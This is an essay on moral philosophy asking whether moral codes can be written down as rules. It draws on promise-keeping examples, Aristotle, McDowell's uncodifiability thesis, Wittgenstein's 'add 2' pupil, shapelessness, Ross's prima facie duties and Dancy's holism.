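# Can Moral Codes Be Written Down as Rules?

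## What it would take to write a moral code down

People judge right and wrong every day, but most of them could not state the rules they judge by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes the judgment that people ought to keep their promises as about as obvious and common as moral judgments get. Children learn it as "keep your promises", but no sensible adult follows the rule in such a simple form.

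Pekka Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* (2023), gives two of the exceptions. It may be right to break a trivial promise if that would do other people a lot of good, and a promise obtained by threats or fraud may give the person who made it no reason to keep it. David Owens, in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (2016), discusses smaller cases. A man has promised to go on holiday with a friend and hurts himself just before they leave. If the injury is bad enough, the promise no longer binds him, and he does not wrong his friend by staying at home. A mother has promised to have lunch with a friend, but her child is waiting at school for a lift. Whichever she chooses, she breaks an obligation to somebody, though little is at stake and she may be fully justified. A better invitation is not an exception, and a conscientious person who has promised to go on the holiday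 does not even consider the appeal of another trip.

An adult who knows that you should keep your promises also knows that the rule has complications. Some promises never bind, some bind and later lapse, and some still bind even when a person is right to break them, so that the person should ask for forgiveness. People draw these distinctions easily in ordinary conversation but would struggle to list them in advance.

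A moral code is the set of standards that a person or group actually judges and acts by, whether or not anyone has stated them. Codifying it means stating it as a finite set of rules that give the right verdict in new cases. Covering new cases is the most important requirement, since anyone can write down verdicts that people have already given. An intuitive moral code and a set of stated rules may agree about every promise judged so far but disagree about the next one, such as a promise made by a small child or by a man who has since lost his memory.

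Much of what people know about promises is tacit knowledge, which they show in what they do but cannot readily put into words. Language is the usual comparison. As Uri Leibowitz points out in *Particularism in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics* (2013), a native speaker can often tell whether a sentence is grammatical without knowing why. People can therefore judge well without being able to state rules. This is no evidence that there are no rules, because a speaker may just "see" a mistake even when the language's grammar is rule-governed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) attributes this reply to defenders of principles. Finding the rules requires elicitation, which is any method of getting people to reveal what they know, such as interviews, paired cases or requests for reasons.

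The natural way to start is to take a simple rule and add exceptions as they turn up: keep your promises, unless someone forced you to make them or you are badly hurt. Soon the exceptions need their own exceptions. An injury excuses a man from a promised holiday, but not if he fell off a ladder on purpose to get out of it. Particularists, the philosophers most sceptical of moral principles, regard this as normal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Constantine Sandis (2021), in *Was Jesus a Moral Particularist?*, remarks that nobody knows how many exceptions a principle can take before it becomes meaningless.

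One can always close the list of exceptions by using a term vague enough to cover them all. "Never break a promise without good reason" has no exceptions, but it is useless because it doesn't say which reasons are good. Väyrynen gives a parallel example with murder. If the word just means wrongful killing, everyone can agree that murder is always wrong without learning anything.

### Hedges, standards and guides

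Whether anyone could finish the list depends partly on what sort of principle goes on it. A hedged principle includes a qualifier such as "other things equal" or "normally". A single counterexample refutes an unhedged principle, which has no such qualifier. Sometimes a hedge stands in for exceptions that somebody could spell out. Terence Irwin (2000), in *Ethics as an inexact science*, gives the example of Latin prepositions, which usually take the accusative case. A student can make this rule exact by replacing "usually" with the short list of prepositions that take the ablative. If the exceptions to keeping promises could be listed in the same way, writing an exact rule about promises would only take patience.

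Even the bare rule "don't break your promises" is ambiguous. Jonathan Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, separates two readings. On the absolute reading, breaking a promise is always wrong overall, whatever else can be said for it. On the contributory reading, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but other features of the act may count for more. (W. D. Ross used the term "prima facie duty" for a duty that always counts but that another duty can outweigh.) The mother with the lunch date is a counterexample to the absolute reading but not to the contributory one. The promise made under threat is a problem for both readings if it really counts for nothing.

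Principles also differ in purpose. A standard explains why acts are right or wrong, whether or not anyone could use it to decide what to do. A guide is a principle for making that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an example from the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is little help to someone choosing shares, whereas an investor can follow the advice "have a diversified portfolio". Many utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, treat that principle as a standard and use ordinary maxims, like the one about promises, as guides in daily life.

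For Väyrynen, a guide is worth having if conscientious people act well more reliably with it than without it, though they may need judgment to apply it. Even the plainest rules require some judgment. Someone applying the rule "No vehicles in the park", made famous by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, has to decide whether a war memorial in the form of a jeep counts as a vehicle.

Generalism is the view that morality, or sound moral thought, depends on principles. Particularism is the view that it does not; Dancy, its best-known defender, calls principles "at best crutches". Väyrynen warns against treating this as a disagreement about psychology. Many generalists grant that some people get by without principles, and many particularists grant that some people follow them. The two sides dispute whether such people can reliably make correct moral judgments.

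Resolving that dispute would not settle whether anyone can write a moral code down. A particularist can keep a list of rules of thumb that sum up how past cases turned out. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Richard Holton with the position that some principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. The claim that no finite set of rules can capture what a good person knows is called the uncodifiability thesis, and it is most closely associated with the philosopher John McDowell.

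### Aristotle on exactness

Doubts about how exact ethics can be go back to Aristotle. In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he tells his audience to be content with conclusions that hold for the most part, because good things do not affect everyone the same way. Wealth has ruined some people, and courage has destroyed others. He says an educated person expects as much precision as the subject allows, and so does not demand rigorous proofs from an orator. He adds that the young make poor students of ethics because they lack experience of the actions it concerns.

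In the passage of Book 2 that later writers quote most, Aristotle says it is hard to specify with whom one should be angry, on what provocation and for how long. People blame someone who strays far from the right amount but not someone who strays a little, and no reasoning will easily fix the point where blame begins. He writes that such things depend on particulars and that "the decision rests with perception".

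Aristotle comes closest to the promise rule when he discusses debts. He says people should generally repay what they owe before they do favours for friends. But if a stranger has ransomed a man from brigands, and the man must now choose between repaying the stranger and ransoming his own father, Aristotle thinks he should ransom his father. Precise rules for all such cases are "scarcely possible", in one translation of Book 9. The discussion of equity in Book 5 applies the same thought to law. A law has to be stated universally even where no universal statement is quite correct, so when an odd case comes up, the judge should supply what the legislator would have said if present. Aristotle compares this with the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

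Scholars disagree about whether this makes Aristotle a particularist. Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, reads him as denying that any series of rules, however complicated, could solve every practical problem. But Kraut also points out that Aristotle thought some rules should never be broken, including those against adultery, theft and murder. On this reading, the good person's "perception" is more than a wordless hunch, because Aristotle describes that person as deliberating well and being able to give reasons.

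Irwin goes further and rejects the particularist label. As he reads the text, Aristotle never relies on the claim that fully qualified rules are impossible. Such rules would be too long to learn and too awkward to use, and a learner who could spot all the features they mention would mostly get the right answer without them. Irwin gives the example of a baker, who could work from a thermometer and a colour chart but would find it easier to learn to recognise when a loaf looks done. He adds that general rules apply even in the ransom case, where the debt gives way because duties to parents rank above duties to repay.

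Leibowitz defends the particularist reading of Aristotle. He argues that Aristotle starts from acts that well-brought-up people already know to be right, then teaches them to explain why those acts are right without appealing to any exceptionless principle. Leibowitz grants that his conclusion is compatible with Irwin's because they define particularism differently, so part of the dispute is about the word. There is still a substantive question of whether a complete rulebook would be impossible to write or just more trouble than it is worth. The equity passage favours the first view, since Aristotle says there that no correct universal statement is possible about some things, while his advice about debts is consistent with both.

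### Four tests of success

Irwin's baker could have a temperature chart or a note that reads "bake until it looks done". Both are written instructions, and they are good for different things. Extracting the rules of a moral code could likewise mean any of four things, listed from the least demanding to the most:

1. Prediction: an outsider can use the list to forecast the verdicts that people with the code will give in new cases.
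2. Reasons: the list states the features that make an act right or wrong in those people's eyes.
3. Teaching: a beginner who learns the list comes to judge better than one who does not.
4. Mechanical application: someone with no moral judgment at all could apply the list and reach the verdicts that a competent judge would reach.

The order is rough, and a list can pass one of these tests while failing another. Suppose a researcher watches an office for a year and notices that the staff forgive a broken lunch date whenever the person who broke it rang from a hospital. The rule "Excuse anyone who rings from a hospital" would predict their verdicts well but get their reasons wrong. The staff care about the injury, so they wouldn't excuse a man who rang from the hospital shop to say he had forgotten his lunch date while buying flowers.

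Philosophers have an extreme version of that list, in which each entry describes a right act and the world around it in complete non-moral detail. Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, so any act that fits one of these descriptions must be right too. A big enough stock of them would never yield a false verdict. But each would be full of irrelevant facts, such as that the act took place east of Hollywood, and Väyrynen notes that it might be too complex for a human even to think. Generalists and particularists agree that such descriptions do not count as principles.

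A list of rules can also describe people's reasons accurately but predict their judgments badly. Many adults would roughly agree that "a promise binds you unless someone forced or tricked you into it, and it gives way to anything that matters much more", and this may be a fair account of their reasons. The rule settles whether to break a promise to meet a friend for lunch when a six-year-old is alone at the school gate. It doesn't settle the same question when the friend has travelled three hours and the child is fourteen and has a book, because it doesn't define "much more".

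The best rule for teaching may be one that no adult lives by. "Keep your promises, and if you think you can't, ask me first" works well for a small child as long as there is someone to ask. A beginner also needs explanations that someone observing adults could skip, starting with what a promise is. John Rawls compared some rules to those of baseball, without which hitting a ball a long way would not be a home run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one family of theories in which promising depends on rules of this kind.

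It is easy to write a rule that can be applied mechanically, but hard to write one that also reaches the competent judge's verdicts. "Keep every promise, whatever happens" needs almost no judgment, but if the mother followed it, she would go to lunch and leave her child at school. Roman law came close to doing both in one narrow area. Under a procedure called *stipulatio*, a person took on an obligation by answering a set question in set words: "Do you promise?", "I promise". A clerk with no moral sense could have checked whether the two people had said the words, but he could not have told anyone what to do in the mother's situation. However, showing that no clerk could apply a list of rules does not show that the list gets the reasons wrong.

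### Describing a code and endorsing it

A list could pass all four tests and still be a list of bad rules, because each test compares the list with the code it came from. If a gang's code is never to talk to the police, writing that down accurately doesn't make it a better code. The "right verdict" in the definition of codification therefore means the verdict that is right according to the code. People can still get that verdict wrong when they are tired or angry, even if they hold the code themselves, just as speakers make grammatical mistakes that they would correct on hearing them back.

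In his chapter on debts, Aristotle does not separate describing a custom from endorsing it. He advises giving parents, brothers, comrades and benefactors what is appropriate to each, and adds, in another translation of Book 9, that "this is what people seem in fact to do". For example, they invite their relatives to weddings and expect them at funerals. This is decent evidence about Greek custom, but it supports the custom only if the people who follow it judge well. Aristotle thought that the well-brought-up ones did. He also thought, in Kraut's summary, that all free males are born with the potential for virtue and practical wisdom, and he did not say the same of women and slaves. A faithful written version of his code would have to include this view, which is easier to state than the rule about ransoms.

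The uncodifiability thesis is about what a good person knows, and calling the person good already implies approval of their moral judgments. Someone can instead record the moral verdicts of a profession or a town without approving of them, but then needs a separate argument before telling anyone else to live by the resulting code.

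## McDowell's argument that virtue cannot be put into rules

John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) makes the best-known case for the uncodifiability thesis. It starts from the good person, whereas many moral philosophers first work out which acts are right and then define virtue as a tendency to do them. Working "from the inside out", McDowell asks what a virtuous person knows. He answers that such a person has a distinctive way of seeing situations, which nobody could write down as a set of rules.

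### What a kind person knows

McDowell's example is kindness. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation calls for it. His reason is that he notices somebody needs something from him, whereas a lioness defending her cubs acts from instinct. McDowell calls this reliable noticing a sensitivity, compares it to perception, and counts what the person notices as knowledge. The kind person need not be able to put this knowledge into words. He may never think of the word "kind" and may simply regard what he does as "the thing to do".

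McDowell then identifies the sensitivity with the virtue itself. If a man visits his neighbour only because he wants a good reputation, the visit doesn't show kindness. If he is kind, noticing that the neighbour is lonely is enough to explain why he goes, so his kindness consists in nothing more than that sensitivity. McDowell also answers the objection that two people can notice the same loneliness and only one of them visit. Following Aristotle, he says that the one who stays at home doesn't see the situation quite as the kind person does, because a desire to do something else has clouded his view.

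Kindness also needs a sense of fairness. Suppose a teacher has one place left on a school trip. A boy will cry if he doesn't get it, but a girl signed up first, and the teacher had told the class that places would go in that order. A teacher who gives the boy the place spares his feelings but wrongs the girl. If a genuine virtue produces only right conduct, a kind teacher must notice the girl's claim as well as the boy's tears, and must be able to tell which matters here. A situation that involves someone's feelings can also involve rights, dangers or anything else, so McDowell concludes that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all. In his view, "kindness", "fairness" and "courage" name different workings of "a single complex sensitivity". This makes codification a bigger task, because a rulebook for kindness would also have to contain the rest of morality.

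### The rulebook picture

Most people would expect to be able to state what the virtuous person knows. The natural model is a deduction that philosophers call a practical syllogism. The major premise is a general rule, such as "Comfort any friend who is in trouble". The minor premise is a fact about the situation, such as that Anna is a friend who is in trouble. It follows logically that one should comfort Anna. The major premise contains all the moral knowledge, and the minor premise takes only ordinary observation. If the model were right, codifying virtue would mean writing out the major premises.

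McDowell finds it "quite implausible" that anyone could write out the rules of a reasonably adult moral outlook. He argues that any code, however subtle its author, would eventually be faced with cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong", and that this need not be because the author has changed her mind. Suppose a woman writes down a rule about comforting friends and then meets a friend who is miserable because his colleagues caught him stealing from the tips jar. He will be comforted only if she agrees that he did nothing wrong. She can see that her rule fails here without having changed her values, and she would have said so on the day she wrote it if asked. McDowell admits in a note that there is no sharp line between changing an outlook and discovering what it already required, but his argument relies on examples of discovery.

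McDowell does not prove that every possible code will run into such cases. The woman can add an exception for friends who want her to excuse a theft, and the failure of shorter codes doesn't show that a longer one would fail too. He appeals instead to Aristotle and to how the matter looks to "an unprejudiced eye". He thinks people resist his claim because they assume that anyone who judges consistently must be following a principle that somebody could state. Otherwise, they think, nothing would make the judgments consistent. McDowell calls this assumption a prejudice and argues against it with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*.

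### The pupil who adds 2

A teacher asks a pupil to start at 2 and keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008. Nobody can get him to admit a mistake, because he thinks he is still doing the same thing.

Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits the rule "add 2", but it also fits the rule "add 2 as far as 1000, then add 4". The two rules agree on the first five hundred numbers and differ on the next, which is 1002 under the first and 1004 under the second. However long a run of correct answers is, some other rule will fit it and diverge later. Asking the pupil what he is doing doesn't help, because he may say "I'm adding 2 each time" and mean it, and still write 1004.

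McDowell criticizes the tendency to imagine that understanding "add 2" is a clockwork-like mechanism in the mind that produces the right numbers. The mechanism is supposed to explain why people are so sure that an ordinary pupil will write 1002 after 1000. He objects that their only evidence for it is the finite run of answers that already made them sure, so postulating it is "an idle intervening step" that gives them no extra reason for confidence.

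McDowell insists that this isn't scepticism, though it sounds like it. He doesn't think teachers should worry about what their pupils will do after 1000, and he doesn't doubt that 1002 is correct. He accepts that one can deduce the next number from the rule and the last number written. He also allows that a scientist might predict the pupil's behaviour from facts about his body, though this would leave something out. McDowell imagines someone who writes 1002 and 1004, as everyone expects, but feels that sheer habit has taken over and that he is no longer going on in the same way. When we trust a pupil to continue the series, we also trust that this won't happen to him.

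McDowell wants to change our view of what the confidence rests on, and he draws on the philosopher Stanley Cavell. For Cavell, people go on in the same way because they share reactions, such as a sense of what is similar to what, what is outrageous, and what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. He calls all this a "whirl of organism" and thinks that human speech and community rest on nothing more. McDowell says this thought causes a kind of vertigo, which people escape by picturing rules as rails that keep them on course.

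McDowell argues that a moral judgment can be correct even if no definition settles it. Suppose two people disagree about whether a remark was cruel, their arguments run out, and one of them says "But don't you see?" Someone who believes correct judgments must follow from rules will think there are only two possibilities. Either the speaker is relying on a definition of cruelty that would settle the matter if he could articulate it, or there is nothing to see and he is just deciding to call the remark cruel. McDowell rejects both. If even adding 2 depends on shared reactions, a judgment about cruelty can plainly depend on them and still be correct.

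### Does the argument prove too much?

This argument applies to every concept, including "add 2". But "add 2" is a good rule: it is short and gives the right answer in infinitely many new cases. If depending on shared reactions made a practice uncodifiable, adding 2 would be uncodifiable too. So the argument cannot show, on its own, that ethics has no code.

McDowell partly concedes this. He accepts the deduction of 1002, and he says in a note that mathematics has no hard cases, which he calls "a significant fact about mathematics". The pupil's story removes one reason for thinking that a moral code must be statable, but the only reason McDowell gives for thinking that it isn't is still his earlier claim that every code will eventually give the wrong answer in some case.

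Adding, however, differs from judging cruelty in a way that matters for the test of mechanical application, because a person with no moral sense can still share the reactions that adding requires. A callous accountant can continue the series as well as anyone. On McDowell's view, he could not reliably apply the rule "Don't be cruel", because that takes at least some feel for the concerns of people who use the word "cruel". Whether a rule can be used without moral judgment depends on which shared reactions its use requires, and the example of the pupil doesn't show what those are for any moral rule.

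Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, objects that McDowell attacks a caricature, since sophisticated believers in principles don't think anyone could apply them mechanically. His main example is Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on maxims they could will as universal law. Someone might conclude from this test that she should be helpful, but she would still need judgment and imagination to work out what would be helpful in her situation and culture. Wallace also thinks McDowell expects too much of principles. In his view, they need not provide a complete view of how to live, because they might only limit what people may do while pursuing whatever else they value. He sees no general reason why even a thoroughly adult view of those limits could not consist of principles.

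The reply about judgment defends only a weaker kind of principle. A principle that takes judgment to apply can still state people's reasons and help a beginner, but it can't be applied mechanically, and McDowell's argument was aimed at mechanical application. The point about limits is a stronger objection. A short list of things that nobody may do covers far less than a view of how to live, and Aristotle, whom McDowell claims to follow, seems to have thought that a few such prohibitions hold without exception.

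### Seeing the salient fact

McDowell replaces the rulebook with the ability to see which fact about a situation matters most. He describes someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. We can explain this by saying that he cares about his friends and sees that this one needs comfort. That explains his motive completely, but it would also be true of a man who stayed with his friend while believing he ought to be somewhere else. To see the act as virtuous, we also need to know why this concern moved him rather than some other concern.

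Wallace gives a clearer example. A driver on his way home from work stops to push a stranger's car out of a snow bank, because he likes to help people and the stranger needs help. If he stopped while taking a badly injured friend to hospital, the same explanation would still be true, but he would have acted badly.

A ranking of concerns could settle this by putting injured friends ahead of stuck cars. McDowell says uncodifiability rules out making such rankings in advance for every predicament. In his view, a virtuous driver sees the injury as the salient fact and drives on. McDowell adds that the salient fact silences the others rather than outweighing them. The degree of danger can affect whether courage requires a person to stay, but when courage does require it, the courageous person doesn't see the danger as any reason to run. A more ordinary example is the man who has promised to go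 on holiday with a friend and does not even consider a more appealing trip.

Seeing what is salient can take effort, and McDowell says that a skilful description of a case, or a reminder of what a concept is for, will sometimes persuade another person. He also recommends humility, because selfish fantasy distorts what people see. General rules have a place in teaching, provided the learner treats them as approximate and understands that the examples carry an implied "and so on". Wallace considers whether McDowell's virtuous person intuits the right answer without being able to justify it. He finds this implausible and thinks a comparison with a connoisseur is more promising.

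This is a plausible description of how thoughtful people decide, but it does not support the uncodifiability thesis. McDowell uses the thesis to rule out rankings and then replaces them with salience. A generalist could say that the driver notices the injury because he long ago absorbed the rule that serious injuries come first. Both sides would expect him to notice the injury and drive on, so his behavior cannot show which side is right.

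Peter Tsu argues that the thesis that virtue cannot be codified depends on McDowell's own conception of virtue. Timpe and Eekhoff (2018), in their review of *Virtue's Reasons*, the collection that includes Tsu's argument, report that he distinguishes four conceptions of virtue. He concentrates on two of them: the absolute conception, which ties virtue to rules without exceptions, and the pro tanto conception, which ties it to rules like Ross's prima facie duties. Tsu concludes that McDowell has no sufficient argument against codifying virtue on either conception, and that it is therefore too soon to call virtue in general uncodifiable.

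Tsu's objection is good, because McDowell's definition of "virtue" is demanding. Most people would call a woman virtuous if she recognised half a dozen duties and weighed them carefully whenever they conflicted, but on McDowell's conception the weighing counts against her. It might be possible to list her duties even if the perceptions of McDowell's ideal person could not be listed. However, the objection includes neither that list nor a method for weighing the duties on it.

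### The argument that right acts share a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be something for a moral code to state. The abstract of their chapter, *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), describes how non-moral information can change a moral verdict. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and thinks it was wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides that the act was right. Later she learns that many more lives were lost as a result, and she returns to her first verdict.

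The example relies on supervenience, as philosophers call the idea that moral differences require non-moral ones. It implies that two worlds exactly alike in every non-moral respect are also morally alike. López de Sa (2008), in *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, shows how their argument proceeds from there. Let D1 be a complete non-moral description of a world in which some act is right. Then, necessarily, if D1 is true, the act is right. The same goes for D2, D3 and every other such description, and joining them together gives one very long conditional:

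If D1 or D2 or D3 or … is true, then the act is right.

Almost everyone accepts supervenience, but people disagree about whether the descriptions of right acts have anything in common. Supervenience alone would allow them to be random. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that people could not then have learned the word "right". A child sees a limited number of examples and then applies the word to acts she has never come across, so the examples must share something that carries over to new cases. A pattern that nobody could detect would not help, because a learner could not tell it apart from no pattern.

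Particularists might say that there is a pattern but that only moral words can express it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith call this false advertising, because they think it amounts to G. E. Moore's old doctrine that moral properties are in a class of their own, not the exciting new claim that there are no moral principles.

Their argument may show less than it appears to, because they use "pattern" very broadly. López de Sa's quotations show that they count anything that enables people to go on to new cases. Such a pattern might be too intricate for anyone to put into words. Its existence would still encourage someone who only wants to predict people's verdicts, but not someone who hopes to write rules that other people can read.

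The long conditional is no use as a moral code. It strings together the complete descriptions that both sides already refuse to count as principles, partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they explain nothing. It would also be impossible to use. The mother who has promised to have lunch with a friend would need a complete description of her world before she could look up whether to collect her child from school, and any change in the facts, however small, would send her to a different entry. Whoever wrote the list would also have to know the right verdict for each world before writing its entry. Teaching addition this way would require a table of every possible sum, which could never be finished and which only someone who could already add would be able to write.

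### Shapelessness

Particularists can accept supervenience and still deny that there is a pattern. They say that morality is shapeless, meaning that right acts have no non-moral feature in common that sets them apart from other acts. Väyrynen writes in *Shapelessness in Context* that the philosopher Simon Blackburn supplied the label, but that the idea is usually traced to a 1981 paper by McDowell. In that paper, McDowell suggested that people may need to understand a moral word before they can see why the things it applies to belong together.

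McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare this with tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but purpose is not a concept in physics, so the grouping makes no sense in physical terms. Anyone who has wanted to open a tin can see what tin openers have in common.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains why particularists need the shapelessness claim. If all right acts shared a non-moral feature, such as producing the most happiness, someone could write a principle linking that feature to rightness, and the uncodifiability thesis would be false. But this shows only that particularists are committed to shapelessness, so they need an independent reason to believe it. They also need to explain how anyone learns to use moral words.

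One explanation comes from Wittgenstein's remarks about games. Suppose one game shares a feature with a second, the second shares a different feature with a third, and the third shares yet another with a fourth. The four games resemble one another like members of a family, though no single feature is shared by all four. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that the games have something in common, since each has at least one of the three features. Tsu replies that hardly anyone has tried to produce a convincing list of this kind for games. He adds that some lists are too trivial to count. For example, all acts of stealing and killing are either stealing or killing, but pointing this out does not codify morality.

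Jonathan Dancy's answer draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose experiments showed that people identify robins as birds faster than they do penguins. This suggests that people learn the features of typical birds and judge unusual birds by how many of those features they have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dancy's view that people could learn "right" in the same way, from typical right acts. This shows that learners don't need a feature that all right acts share. However, resemblance to typical cases enables people to judge new ones, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith could count it as a pattern in their undemanding sense.

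McDowell's own explanation is that only people who share a way of life can see the relevant similarities. Tsu gives an example from China, where an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents is showing filial piety. A foreigner might watch several of these dances and notice what they have in common without knowing why they are pious. He could probably recognise the next dance, but he wouldn't know what else a pious son should do.

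In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell also uses the way people learn virtue as evidence against his opponents. Pupils learn from a few examples and a little talk about why each was the thing to do. If they acquire a universal formula, they must somehow work it out from this sparse teaching, though their teachers cannot state it either. McDowell finds it more plausible that teaching changes which similarities the pupils are sensitive to. This is a fair point against a hidden formula, but it leaves open which features of the acts the pupils have become sensitive to.

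Jackson, Pettit and Smith object to the idea that only our responses unite right acts. They argue that people who debate morality constantly appeal to similarities between the acts themselves. For example, people ask defenders of abortion why they oppose infanticide, and ask those who condemn contraception as unnatural why they don't condemn spectacles. López de Sa thinks the idea can survive this objection. On his account, people who argue about values presuppose that they would value the same things on reflection. The question about spectacles can then be a fair challenge between people who respond alike, even if only their responses unite the acts they condemn.

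Neither side has established its conclusion. As Tsu points out, McDowell claims only that there need not be a non-moral pattern, whereas Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim that there must be one. McDowell's claim is weaker and so easier to defend. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and says that for all he knows it may be true or false. He also argues that shapelessness would not be unique to morality, since the things we call "pain" or "belief" may also share no pattern that can be described in non-psychological terms.

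Shapelessness would rule out only codes written entirely in non-moral language. It would not rule out "Don't humiliate people", because "humiliate" already carries a moral judgment. Particularists disagree among themselves about rules that link one moral idea to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some accept that an act's being just is always a reason to do it, while Dancy rejects even that. A manager who can recognise humiliation could follow the rule against it and treat her staff better as a result. The callous accountant would first have to ask her what counts as humiliating, and she might be able to give him only examples.

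## Whether moral reasons behave regularly enough for rules

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross gave a short list of what matters morally: duties to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, show gratitude, promote justice, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. He called these prima facie duties, and any of them can be outweighed by another. Jonathan Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an unjust act that saves Holland from flooding, where the injustice counts against the act but preventing the flood matters more.

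A duty still counts when a stronger one outweighs it. Brad Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad*, imagines that he can call an ambulance only by taking coins whose owner he will never be able to trace. He would be right to take them, but it would still be stealing, and that would count against it.

Ross did not rank his duties. Hooker shows what a strict ranking would look like: never do A; never do B unless necessary to avoid A; never do C unless necessary to avoid A or B; and so on. This would settle every conflict between different duties, but such a ranking is hard to write. For example, a trivial promise can give way to a large benefit for other people, but Väyrynen points out that an important promise may outweigh a small benefit. So neither keeping promises nor helping people can always rank above the other. Ross left such conflicts to judgment. His list describes people's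 reasons and would be some use to a beginner, but nobody could use it to predict verdicts in close cases.

### Dancy's case against the list

Dancy thinks even Ross's list is a mistake. He holds that a feature that favours an act in one case may count for nothing, or against the act, in another, a view called holism about reasons. Ross assumed that a feature that counts in favour of one act counts in favour of every act that has it.

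The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates holism with the example of a joke that Tom thinks of at dinner. Normally, the joke's humor is a reason to tell it. If the joke would offend another guest, its humor may be no reason at all to tell it. If the man next to Tom has fresh stitches in his stomach, the funnier the joke is, the more reason Tom has not to tell it.

Particularists have names for the circumstances that affect whether something is a reason and how strong it is. A defeater stops something from being a reason, as the offence does here. This is different from outweighing it, because an outweighed reason would still count in favour of telling the joke. An enabler is a condition that must hold for something to be a reason, such as an audience that will enjoy the joke. An intensifier makes a reason stronger. If the dinner has become much too gloomy, Tom has more reason than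 usual to be funny.

Dancy argues that reasons for belief work this way too. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if a man believes he has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, the fact that something looks red is a reason for him to think it is blue. Dancy sees no reason why morality should be different. But Hooker suspects that the full reason for thinking the thing is red includes the belief that conditions are normal. He also doubts that any premise about belief could support such a surprising conclusion about action.

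Dancy also gives moral examples. It may be considerate to wipe the sweat off a torturer's brow, but that doesn't count in favour of doing it. A man who has promised not to keep his next three promises may have a reason not to do the next thing he promises. Another of Dancy's examples is a promise made under threat.

Ross thought people come to understand that promises always count morally in the same way they learn arithmetic. They see that two matches and two matches make four, find the same with balls on a wire, and come to understand that two and two must always make four. Similarly, they see that one promise counts, then another, and come to understand that all promises do. Dancy asks what anyone could notice about one promise that shows that every other promise must count too. One answer is that a fact is a reason if it would settle the matter when no other fact was relevant. Dancy compares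 this to working out what one footballer contributed to a win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field.

Hooker questions whether particular cases come first. Parents tell their children that lying is bad, not that lying is bad on this occasion.

### Eight versions of one promise

Dancy sometimes claimed that holism makes moral principles impossible, but he later admitted that this was "rash", as Mark Schroeder (2007) quotes in *A Matter of Principle*. An example shows why. A man wants Nadia to do something, and three yes-or-no facts are relevant: whether she promises to do it, whether he threatens her to get a promise, and whether the act would be wrong. These facts can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways.

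| Promise? | Threat? | Wrong act? | What happens | Does a promise give Nadia a reason to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | She agrees to feed his cat. | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | He threatens to scratch her car, so she agrees to feed his cat. | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | She cheerfully agrees to poison a neighbour's cat. | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | He threatens to scratch her car, so she agrees to poison the neighbour's cat. | No |
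| No | No | No | He asks her to feed his cat, and she says she is busy. | No |
| No | Yes | No | He threatens to scratch her car, but she still won't feed his cat. | No |
| No | No | Yes | He asks her to poison the neighbour's cat, and she refuses. | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | He threatens to scratch her car, but she still won't poison the neighbour's cat. | No |

The last column covers only what a promise contributes. Nadia may have other reasons to feed the cat, for example that it is hungry.

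Nadia's promise is a reason in the first row but not in the next three, as a holist would expect. Yet one short rule fits all eight rows: "If you promised to do something, that is a reason to do it, unless somebody forced you to promise or the act is wrong." The force of a promise can therefore vary with the context and still follow a rule. Väyrynen makes this reply to Dancy, as do Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, whose book *Principled Ethics* (2006) defends generalism. They point out that a principle can mention defeaters and enablers as well as reasons.

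Richard Holton uses compost to make the same point in *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), a pair of papers by him and Garrett Cullity. The worms in a compost heap die if it gets too acid or too alkaline, so alkaline material is good for an acid heap and bad for an alkaline one. A gardener can still work out a finite set of rules for looking after the worms. Holton concludes that particularists need more than holism and must also claim that infinitely many things can be morally relevant.

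Real promises can fail in more ways than Nadia's. Väyrynen gives a longer rule, under which a promise is always a reason if it was informed and uncoerced, it requires nothing impermissible, and the person who received it has not cancelled it. He leaves a blank for any other conditions. With ten yes-or-no facts, the table would have 1,024 rows, but if each new fact is just another exception, it adds only one clause to the rule. The rule would fail only if the exceptions never ran out or if they combined in no regular way.

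Some apparent exceptions need no new clause in the rule. Hooker counts a promise to break a promise to someone else as an immoral promise. If he is right, the man who promised not to keep his next three promises promised to do wrong, and the short rule already excludes such promises.

Applying even the short rule takes judgment. Hooker warns against treating a weak bargaining position as coercion, because then nobody could rely on a desperate person's promise, and desperate people often badly need others to trust their promises. Since "wrong" is a moral word, a clerk with no moral sense would also need somebody else to fill in the third column.

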